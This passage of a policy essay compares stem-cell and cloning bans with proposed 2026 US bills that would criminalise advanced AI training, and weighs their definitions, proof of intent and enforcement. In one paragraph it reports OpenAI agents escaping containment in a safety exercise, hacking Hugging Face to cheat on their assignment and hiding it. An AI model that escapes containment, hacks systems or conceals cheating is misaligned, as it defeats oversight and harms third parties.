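| France | 2% | 4% | 4% | Ban with authorised exceptions |
| Italy | 1% | 4% | 2% | Ban on embryo research from 2004 |
| All 10 constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% | |
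| All 34 flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% | |

The constrained countries had less than half the share of human embryonic stem-cell research that their strength in related fields would predict. Comparing fields within a country accounts for its wealth and the size of its scientific community, but not for public attitudes to embryo research. There is also no earlier period to compare with, because nobody had isolated these cells before 1998.

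Japan's share in the table fell short by about as much as Germany's, even though Japan's guidelines allowed the research with approval from both an institution's own board and the ministry. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing such shortfalls to prison sentences.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act already prevented scientists from creating stem-cell lines there, and the Stem Cell Act of 2002 dealt with imported ones. According to The New Atlantis, the 2002 act prohibited importing and using embryonic stem cells in principle, but allowed permits for lines created before 2002 from embryos left over from fertility treatment. The research had to serve important aims that other methods could not achieve. Importing cells without approval, or deliberately giving false information to get it, carried up to three years in prison.

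Collaborating abroad was also risky for German scientists. German law can punish someone in Germany for assisting an act in another country, even if the act is legal there. A biologist in Berlin who advised an Israeli laboratory on newer cell lines might therefore have faced prosecution for helping with work that was legal in Israel. American scientists could collaborate abroad more freely, and this was one of the main ways they coped with the 2001 policy.

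German scientists collaborated less in embryonic stem-cell research, but they didn't stop. They made up 8% of American scientists' foreign partners in that field, compared with 12% in other stem-cell research and 10% in RNAi. The difference could reflect fear of prosecution or the small number of Germans working on these cells. In 2008 the Bundestag moved the cutoff date for imported lines to 1 May 2007 and removed the liability for work abroad. Comparing German output before and after that year is a limited test of the law's effect, because both changes happened together and a substitute for embryonic cells appeared at almost the same time.

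### Whether scientists moved

In 2001, politicians worried that stem-cell scientists would leave the United States. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in the field, moved from San Francisco to Britain that year and blamed political uncertainty, although he had decided to go before Bush announced his stem-cell policy.

*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports surveys of 365 American stem-cell scientists in late 2005 and 1,029 other biomedical researchers a few months later. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others.

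State laws seem to have been part of the reason. Respondents rated their likelihood of leaving on a scale from one to ten. After adjusting for age, tenure and other factors, Levine found that working in a state with restrictive rules raised stem-cell scientists' ratings by 1.1 points more than it raised those of other researchers in the same state. Some of these rules were criminal laws. For example, a 1989 Pennsylvania statute makes some experiments on an "unborn child" a felony and may cover the creation of stem-cell lines. This part of the survey is therefore more relevant to criminal bans than the studies of federal funding are, although Levine did not separate states with criminal penalties from those without.

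Scientists who told Levine they might leave did not necessarily do so. Only about a third of the stem-cell scientists he contacted gave usable answers, and those unhappy with the rules may have been more likely to reply. When he asked what would decide a move, 37% of laboratory heads put good collaborators first and 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research.

Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) found that stem-cell scientists had received more job offers than other biomedical researchers, especially from abroad, but the foreign offers were too few for a firm conclusion, as BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* reported. The addresses on scientists' published papers show no clear exodus from the United States after 2001. Moves abroad rose briefly in 2003, though the rise could be due to chance. Moves to California increased after its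 voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in November 2004.

Moving to another state was much easier than emigrating and offered nearly the same freedom. A nationwide criminal ban would have removed that option, so the lack of mass emigration after 2001 is poor evidence that scientists would stay in the country under such a ban.

### A survey during legal uncertainty

President Obama lifted Bush's limit in March 2009. In August 2010 a federal judge blocked the new policy, and grants stopped for about two weeks until an appeals court suspended the order. The case continued into 2011.

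That November Levine surveyed American stem-cell scientists again. Of 370 respondents, 50 (about 14%) said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem-cell research, 34 (9%) were shifting away from it and 44 (12%) said uncertainty was impeding their research, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. The same person could belong to more than one group. Some scientists who worked only with other types of stem cell also reported harm.

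Respondents to Levine's survey were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the halt itself (Cell Press, *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists*, 2011). This makes sense, because a laboratory can survive two weeks without a grant, but projects last years, and a scientist deciding whether to hire someone has to guess what the rules will be in three years' time. The results suggest that a proposed ban, or one being challenged in court, could slow research before anyone enforces it.

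The survey recorded what scientists said soon after an alarming event, and it had no comparison group. It also had no follow-up, so it is hard to know how many of the 50 who were delaying eventually went ahead.

### Reprogrammed cells as a substitute

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells by activating four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each reported doing the same with human cells. The method needs no eggs or embryos, and it can turn a patient's own cells into stem cells for study or treatment. Producing such cells had been the main scientific reason for research cloning.

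Some scientists gave up cloning even where it was legal. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that created Dolly, had a British licence to clone human embryos for research on motor neurone disease. In November 2007 he said he would not use it and would work with reprogrammed cells instead. If Britain had banned research cloning that autumn, his decision would have looked like a success for the ban.

Australia's change of law is hard to interpret for the same reason. The country began to allow research cloning in 2006, but the regulator issued the first licences only in 2008, to a fertility company in Sydney. By then any laboratory could try the alternative without a licence or a supply of human eggs. The slow start might mean that the earlier ban had discouraged researchers from learning the techniques, or that most of them no longer wanted to clone embryos.

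The effect on embryonic stem cell research is less simple. Reprogrammed cells replaced embryonic ones in some experiments, but scientists also needed embryonic cells as a standard for judging the reprogrammed ones. *The race is on*, a study of papers from 2008 to 2010, found that American publications on embryonic stem cells grew more slowly than foreign ones and then declined in 2010, just as federal policy became more generous. The decline might be a delayed effect of the old federal limit, or Americans might have been moving to reprogrammed cells faster than others.

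Restrictions might also have encouraged the invention of induced pluripotent stem cells, the substitute for embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka has said he wanted to avoid destroying embryos after he looked at one through a microscope and thought of his daughters. That ethical motive would have existed without any law, but Japan's slow approvals gave scientists a practical reason to welcome an alternative.

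### Separating deterrence, displacement and delay

These studies used different kinds of data, and each kind can distinguish only some of a law's possible effects.

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly counts in one field | Delay from a permanent end, if the work resumes | The law, loss of supply and loss of interest |
| Comparison with a similar field | A restriction's effect from general trends in science | Deterrence at home and displacement abroad |
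| Comparison of countries' shares | Weakness in one field from weakness in science generally | The law and the public attitudes behind it |
| Tracking scientists' addresses | People who moved from people who stayed | People who stayed and continued, and people who stayed and changed subject |
| Surveys of scientists | Delaying a project from dropping it | Intentions and later behaviour |

Displacement can also make a restriction look more damaging than it was. Suppose that two regions would each have published 100 papers and that a restriction cuts the first region's output to 60. If the missing 40 papers never appear anywhere, the first region publishes 60% as many papers as the second. If scientists in the second region write them instead, that region publishes 140 papers and the figure falls to 43%, although the world has lost no research. Furman and colleagues compared American output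 with foreign output, so their estimates could have this problem. Vakili and colleagues report that researchers in China, India and Brazil did tell an interviewer that American reluctance had made the field more attractive to them.

Furman's data to 2007 show American output returning to about the predicted level but not exceeding it. The recovery suggests that the policy mostly postponed the work, but if scientists had only postponed their experiments, they should later have published more than predicted as they caught up. Some of the missing experiments may have come later, foreign laboratories may have done others first, and some may never have happened. Finding out would require following individual projects from the grant application onwards, including those that scientists abandoned.

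## Bills that would make training advanced AI a crime

The limit on federal funding held back American stem-cell research for some years, but a similar limit would hardly affect AI companies, which train their models with private money. In 2026 American legislators considered two bills, one in Congress and one in Tennessee, that would impose prison sentences instead.

The federal bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493.

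### A ban, a pause and a charter

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and no office could grant an exception. For other advanced AI, it would impose a pause, followed by a licensing regime.

*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single additions or multiplications). Many companies could afford a training run of that size. An Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. Renting them at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $14 million. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold. The bill would not stop all AI development, although a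 widely shared post on X claimed on the day of the announcement that it would. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years, as Canada's 16-year wait for regulations on surrogates' expenses suggests. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

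After the pause, according to Stan, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, adds that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

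Anyone who violated or tried to violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as for a first offence of distributing most Schedule I drugs. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. A court would order it, according to *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post by a software engineer (Ganglani, 2026). Such a penalty is hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was convicted in 2002 of obstructing the Enron investigation, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

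### Whether models already on sale are superintelligent

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. In both versions, a system qualifies if it meets either of two tests.

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability test | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
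| Danger test | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to pass the ability test, a clause missing from Stan's account of the bill.

The result of the ability test depends on which tasks testers choose and which people they compare the model with. Suppose testers list 100 kinds of mental work, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them and the best specialist at 30. The model would meet both the bill's definition and the September summary's if compared with the average adult. If compared with specialists, it would probably still meet the summary's definition, because 30 kinds of work is a broad range, but not the bill's, because 30 is not most of 100.

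A prosecutor could therefore make a plausible case that the best models on sale already met the earlier definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement. According to the article, the company's president said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals people at most mental work. The later definition would cover such a model only if it were compared with fairly ordinary people.

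Ganglani argues that no current model qualifies, because the best ones still fail tasks a competent intern can do. This argument is weak, since a system can outperform humans at most tasks and still fail some simple ones. The danger test is stricter, and no model on sale is known to meet it. Nobody could safely check a model against the whole test.

Existing models are more likely to fall under another part of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even for internal company use, if it had even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others are the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers, to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological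 weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The best evidence in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, comes from the bill's sponsors. Their September press release said today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and hack into computers. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but a system that automates research qualifies even if it doesn't greatly accelerate it.

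Deception is at least as common. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. According to Axios, they also tried to hide their cheating. A court that read the list literally would find that those agents had at least two forbidden traits. The ban on possession could also apply to people who had only downloaded a capable model.

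Casar described the precursor clause as one of the bill's main features, so its breadth is probably deliberate. The clause would let the authorities act before anyone had built a superintelligence, which would avoid the difficulty the Justice Department saw in banning only the last step of cloning. But it would also make many existing products illegal, which people would not expect from the sponsors' promise of a temporary pause.

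### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence would be five years shorter than the minimum for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although Sanders and Casar describe the penalties as similar. Since 2004, the Atomic Energy Act has required 25 years to life in prison for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority.

A separate federal law does set a 20-year maximum, for people who help a foreign terrorist power's programme for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors may have had that law in mind. The Atomic Energy Act's penalty for wilfully running a reactor without a licence is only ten years, unless the offender meant to harm the United States or help another country.

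The nuclear offence is narrower. The Act counts a device as an atomic weapon only if its main purpose is use as a weapon or the development of one. Someone building a bomb knows that purpose from the start, but an AI company may train a model to write software and then find that it can also break into networks. The nuclear offence also requires the accused to act knowingly, whereas the AI bill, according to Reason, would punish reckless violations too. The AI bill's sentences are lighter, but people could more easily commit its offence without intending to.

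### Proving intent when the result is unknown

He Jiankui knew which embryos he had edited before a doctor placed them in a womb, but an AI developer learns much of what a model can do only by training and testing it. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall with more computing power, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear.

American courts usually require proof that the accused knew the facts that made an act criminal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a man charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun knew his rifle could fire automatically. If the AI bill required the same knowledge, a developer surprised by a model's abilities would have a good defence to a charge of developing it.

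Recklessness is easier to prove. It usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would have to show that the accused was aware of a serious risk and went ahead, but not that anyone expected a superintelligence. What prosecutors could prove would change as the work progressed.

| Stage | What the developer can know | What prosecutors could try to prove |
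|---|---|---|
| Planning | The number of operations, almost exactly; the model's abilities, only as a forecast | A knowing breach of the pause; recklessness about superintelligence, from forecasts and staff warnings |
| Training | Test results from versions saved along the way | That the accused saw a forbidden ability emerging and continued |
| Testing the finished model | Its measured abilities, though tests can miss some | Knowing possession, if the company keeps the model |
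| Use or release | How the model behaves in practice | Knowing deployment |

The pause would be the easiest part to enforce in court, because a company has to plan and pay for its computing power in advance. A charge of possessing or deploying a forbidden system would also be fairly easy to prove once the company had test results. A charge of developing one would be hard to prove, although this is what the bill's supporters most want to prevent.

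These rules could discourage testing, since a company that never measures a forbidden ability creates less evidence against itself. Courts partly address this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge if the accused believed a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid learning it. But it is hard to prove that someone skipped a test to avoid learning the result and not to save time. Compulsory tests would work better, combined with protection for developers who promptly report a forbidden trait. Without that protection, a developer who reported one would be admitting to possessing an illegal system.

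Prosecutors might prefer to charge an attempt, because they would not have to show that the model was a superintelligence. They would normally have to prove that the accused intended to build one and took a substantial step towards it. Some developers use names that would help to prove intent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A jury would still have to decide which training runs were substantial steps.

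Prosecutors would also have to decide whom to charge among the hundreds of people who may work on a large model, and they would have to prove each defendant's own state of mind. An engineer who keeps the chips running may know the size of the run but never see a forecast of the model's abilities. Senior managers and the leaders of safety teams would be more likely to have read the warnings. The people who wrote the warnings might be among those most at risk of prosecution if they then kept working on the model.

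### Tennessee's felony of training a companion

As first filed, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversation, or to act as a companion. Class A felonies in Tennessee, which include second-degree murder, carry 15 to 60 years in prison. The upper limit is three times the maximum in the federal bill.

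Some of the bill's other provisions, such as a ban on training AI to encourage suicide, had a more obvious purpose. But the offence of training AI to provide emotional support could have covered nearly every large chatbot, because general-purpose chatbots learn to comfort people from ordinary human writing. A developer can be almost certain of this before training, so prosecutors would have had less trouble proving knowledge than under the federal bill.

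Tennessee's legislature replaced the offence with a study before the bill became law in May 2026, so the state never tested whether it could enforce a criminal ban on training.

### Arguments over the federal bill

The sponsors mainly argue that companies have admitted they are losing control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover a breach by its agents. It adds that all three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate. The sponsors think the companies have done little to keep those promises, and Casar objects that other industries do not get to set their own tolerance for risk.

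The incidents are good evidence that voluntary safeguards can fail, but a regulator with the power to inspect laboratories and halt training could address the same failures without the threat of prison.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity". The profession is therefore divided, though we can't tell from a handful of signatories how many of their colleagues agree.

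Some critics share the sponsors' worries. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) calls a permanent ban by one country too broad and expects it to leave the United States behind. He also considers the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do, and fears that this difficulty could let an authoritarian government manipulate the rules. He wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors changed the definition, but the new definition has the same measurement problem.

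Marcus prefers a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. This licensing regime would give companies a reason to work on safety, because success would allow them to build. Under the Sanders–Casar ban, they would have to persuade Congress to change the law. Legislatures sometimes relax such bans, as Australia's did for research cloning, but Germany has kept its cloning ban since 1990.

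Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". President Trump opposes the idea of a ban. In the week the sponsors introduced the bill, he described AI as a race with China and said whoever gets superintelligence first "wins". The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would apply even without them.

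The bill had little chance in a Congress controlled by Republicans, and neither chamber had voted on it by early December 2026. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and hoped that some Republicans would support it in the next Congress. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because the September bill uses the term only once and, according to Reason, never defines it.

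### Penalties without prison

Legislators have other proposals that would restrain AI companies without jailing researchers.

| Proposal | Main requirement | How it would be enforced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Developers of very large models take part in a federal testing programme before deployment | At least $1 million for each day of violation | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
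| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards officials write safety guidelines | Companies follow them voluntarily | Proposed in the House |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government can block a dangerous model | A court must first find an imminent catastrophic risk | Circulating in Congress in October 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, and puts its testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would focus especially on systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains or modify themselves to escape human control. That resembles the Sanders–Casar definition, but S. 2938 would have such systems tested and would not make it an offence to train them.

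The fine might not stop a rich company. One with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, and the minimum daily fine would be less than 2% of that. Ganglani argues that a company can treat any fine as a cost of doing business, even under European law, where fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. That ceiling applies to prohibited uses of AI. For developers of general-purpose models, it is usually 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be about $600 million for the same company. But fines under S. 2938 grow each day a violation lasts, and the bill sets no maximum.

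The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would rely on voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Common Dreams. Some companies had already promised more than the bill would call for.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The company's evaluators would need no licence, and the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

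Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would examine how dangerous the model is, so the government would not have to prove what any researcher knew or intended. But "imminent" catastrophe is a hard standard to meet for an unreleased model. The evidence might be convincing only after people had begun to use the model, and if the developer had published the weights by then, a court order could not recall the copies.

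If S. 5493 and S. 2938 do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

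## How far the record applies to AI training

No country is known to have jailed anyone for training an AI model, so evidence on what a criminal ban on training would do has to come from other fields. The table compares those fields on seven features that seem to have influenced how well the laws on cloning, embryo editing and drugs worked.

| Feature | Human cloning | Germline editing | Drug science | Frontier AI training |
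|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Low; the work fits inside a fertility clinic | Low, for the same reason | Low for a therapist or a small laboratory | High for the largest data centres |
| Who can do it | A few skilled teams at most | More teams than in 2018 | Thousands of chemists and therapists | About a dozen companies near the frontier |
| Earnings | Very little | Little, unless parents pay for enhancement | Large in the illegal market, modest in research | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
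| Substitutes | Reprogrammed cells; donated eggs and sperm | Embryo testing | Compounds not yet on a schedule | Existing models; small specialised ones |
| Legal line | Clear for implantation | Clear for implantation | Clear for listed substances | Clear for computing power, vague for ability |
| Professional opinion | Almost all against births | Mostly against births | Divided | Divided |
| Other countries | Dozens ban it; others have no law | Many forbid it | Nearly all control the main drugs, under treaties | The United States and China both permit it |

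None of the three fields resembles AI training in every respect. AI training and drug science both have eager customers and a divided profession, and under those conditions some therapists kept working in secret for decades. But AI training needs equipment that few organisations can afford, which drug science does not.

Professional opinion may matter more than its single row in the table suggests. Most biologists opposed cloning babies before legislators did, so the statutes gave legal force to a norm that universities and journals already followed. A law against AI training would have to create much of a similar norm itself, among people who have chosen careers building more capable models.

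### Costs, companies and the gap with China

A leading training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, several hundred times what Mark Hunt said he had spent on the cloning laboratory in Nitro. Poleg charts estimates up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the cost has grown roughly tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

Final training runs also account for a small part of spending on computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs for models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A ban on large training runs would leave many of those experiments legal, much as a ban on implantation leaves laboratory work on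 embryos legal.

Five American developers lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many Nvidia H100 chips their computing power was equivalent to in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
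| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Spending has risen steeply since. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Including China's six leading AI firms, about a dozen organisations could probably train a model at or near the frontier. Many more could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the federal bill's pause would begin. The argument that only a few firms need watching is therefore much stronger for a ban at the frontier than for the bill's pause.

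American models still lead Chinese ones, but only by months. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre put the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind. Three months later another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

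That was probably premature. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. In November, the top two models on Epoch AI's general index were American. The gap depends on the test, and a few months either way would greatly change what an American ban could achieve on its own.

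### Why a training ban might be enforceable

The largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and demand for electricity, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Without any power of inspection, Epoch AI estimated in *Huawei Horinger* that a site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. It used satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. By contrast, the FDA's investigators inspected Clonaid's laboratory only after a caretaker became suspicious.

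Inspectors could find a data center and still not know what its chips are doing. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers, and most proposals would leave serving customers legal. The Justice Department described a similar difficulty in 2002, when it warned that a banned embryo transfer would look like ordinary fertility treatment. Inspectors would need a way to tell training a model from running one, and Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that the technical tools for this are still only prototypes and demonstrations. A developer might also hide a training run.

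Specialised chips give governments a second point of control. A few factories make almost all the advanced ones, and Epoch AI reports that five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A single supplier mattered in LSD research too, where many projects ended when Sandoz stopped providing the drug. Underground chemists could make more LSD, but nobody can make an advanced chip in a small clandestine workshop. Control over chips is weaker because companies have already bought millions of them and Huawei makes its own.

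Many employees would also know about a forbidden project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. He proposes rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

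As an invented example, suppose 500 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The probability that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For a team of ten, the number of authors on He Jiankui's manuscript, it is about 90%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence one another, and a company could lower them by choosing people it trusts. If each person's chance were 0.1%, the probability that none of the 500 reported the project would be about 61%. A large staff therefore helps detection most if the law gives employees a safe place to report and a reason to do so, both of which He's foreign confidants lacked.

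### A company and an employee in Becker's model

In Becker's model, a company breaks the law if it expects to be better off than by obeying. Suppose that a company would be worth $500 billion if it trained a forbidden model and escaped conviction, and nothing if a court dissolved it. If the company and all its rivals obeyed, it would be worth $400 billion. With q as the chance of conviction, it goes ahead if

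(1 − q) × 500 > 400.

Any chance of conviction above 20% is enough to deter the company. But if foreign rivals keep training and take its customers, obeying the ban might leave it worth only $200 billion, and the chance of conviction would then have to exceed 60%. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would not deter the company in either case, even if conviction were certain, because it would cost less than 0.1% of the company's value.

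The threat of dissolution could therefore restrain a prosperous company with conspicuous data centres. It would work less well on a company close to bankruptcy, which has as little to lose as a scientist whose career is already over. Prosecutors would also have to be willing to seek the penalty, and they might hesitate to dissolve a company whose products millions of people use at work.

An engineer at the company faces a different choice. Suppose the job pays $600,000 a year more than a lawful one, and the engineer considers a conviction as bad as losing $6 million. The engineer would leave if the chance of being convicted for a year's work were above 10%. Prosecutors would probably charge only a few of the hundreds of people involved, so many engineers could reasonably think their own risk was below that and stay.

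A reward for informants makes the lawful alternative more attractive. If the company faced a $100 million penalty, a 10% reward would be $10 million. An engineer who thought a report had a one-in-ten chance of earning it would value reporting at $1 million, more than the extra pay. For ordinary staff, money and protection for informants might do more than a longer prison sentence.

Scher expects criminalisation to cut total effort in frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate informal and speculative. The estimate relies on Nagin's review of deterrence, which mainly concerns ordinary crime. The stem-cell record suggests a smaller effect. Countries that restricted embryonic stem-cell research still produced around 40% of the papers expected of them. Many of these countries allowed some of the work, so a complete ban should reduce research further, but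 nobody has measured a fall in a field with comparable demand that was as large as the one Scher expects.

Even a fall of that size might not end progress. If 10,000 people now do the relevant research and 5% carry on, 500 remain. AI systems, which prison sentences will not deter, could also do some of the research of those who stop.

### Commercial and military value

Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to the same Epoch AI survey. People who wanted to clone humans had no comparable revenue to lose, and industry associations supported restraint when Congress considered banning cloned babies. Barnett expects AI companies to keep lobbying against restrictions, and voters who rely on AI at work may join them.

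But part of this resistance comes from competition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March, quotes the heads of two leading developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such promises are easy to make while the conditions remain unmet, but they suggest some companies want protection from rivals more than they want to race.

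Military demand is a harder problem. Governments gave up nothing of strategic value by banning human cloning and the creation of edited babies, because no army needed either. A government that considers advanced AI essential to its defence can exempt its own laboratories from a ban, and a criminal law cannot restrain the state that enforces it. Supporters of a ban answer that governments have accepted limits on weapons they valued. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those treaties reduced existing arsenals and left each country with thousands of warheads.

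### Falling computing needs and an ageing threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a training run that takes 10^25 operations and costs $14 million today would take about 4 × 10^22 operations and cost about $58,000 in five years, even if chips became no cheaper. At the faster rate, the cost would drop below $4,000 in two years.

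If this trend roughly continues, the features that make AI training easy to police will disappear. Training a forbidden model might eventually require no more equipment than a small university department owns, and enforcement would then face the same problems as it does with drug laboratories. The law could lower its threshold as methods improve, as is usually suggested, but each reduction would cover more people and more harmless projects, and at some point the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers.

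A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies spend more on training. The first model above 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 by 2030. Computing power also doesn't track ability closely. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into refining a smaller model. Within a few years, a threshold set in 2026 could cover many routine products and still miss a dangerous one.

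British embryo law went out of date in a similar way, until Parliament defined the embryos it would permit instead of naming forbidden techniques. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly follows this approach by allowing only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. It would ban larger runs. Allowing only approved methods would keep up with new techniques better than listing forbidden ones, but much ordinary research would need permission.

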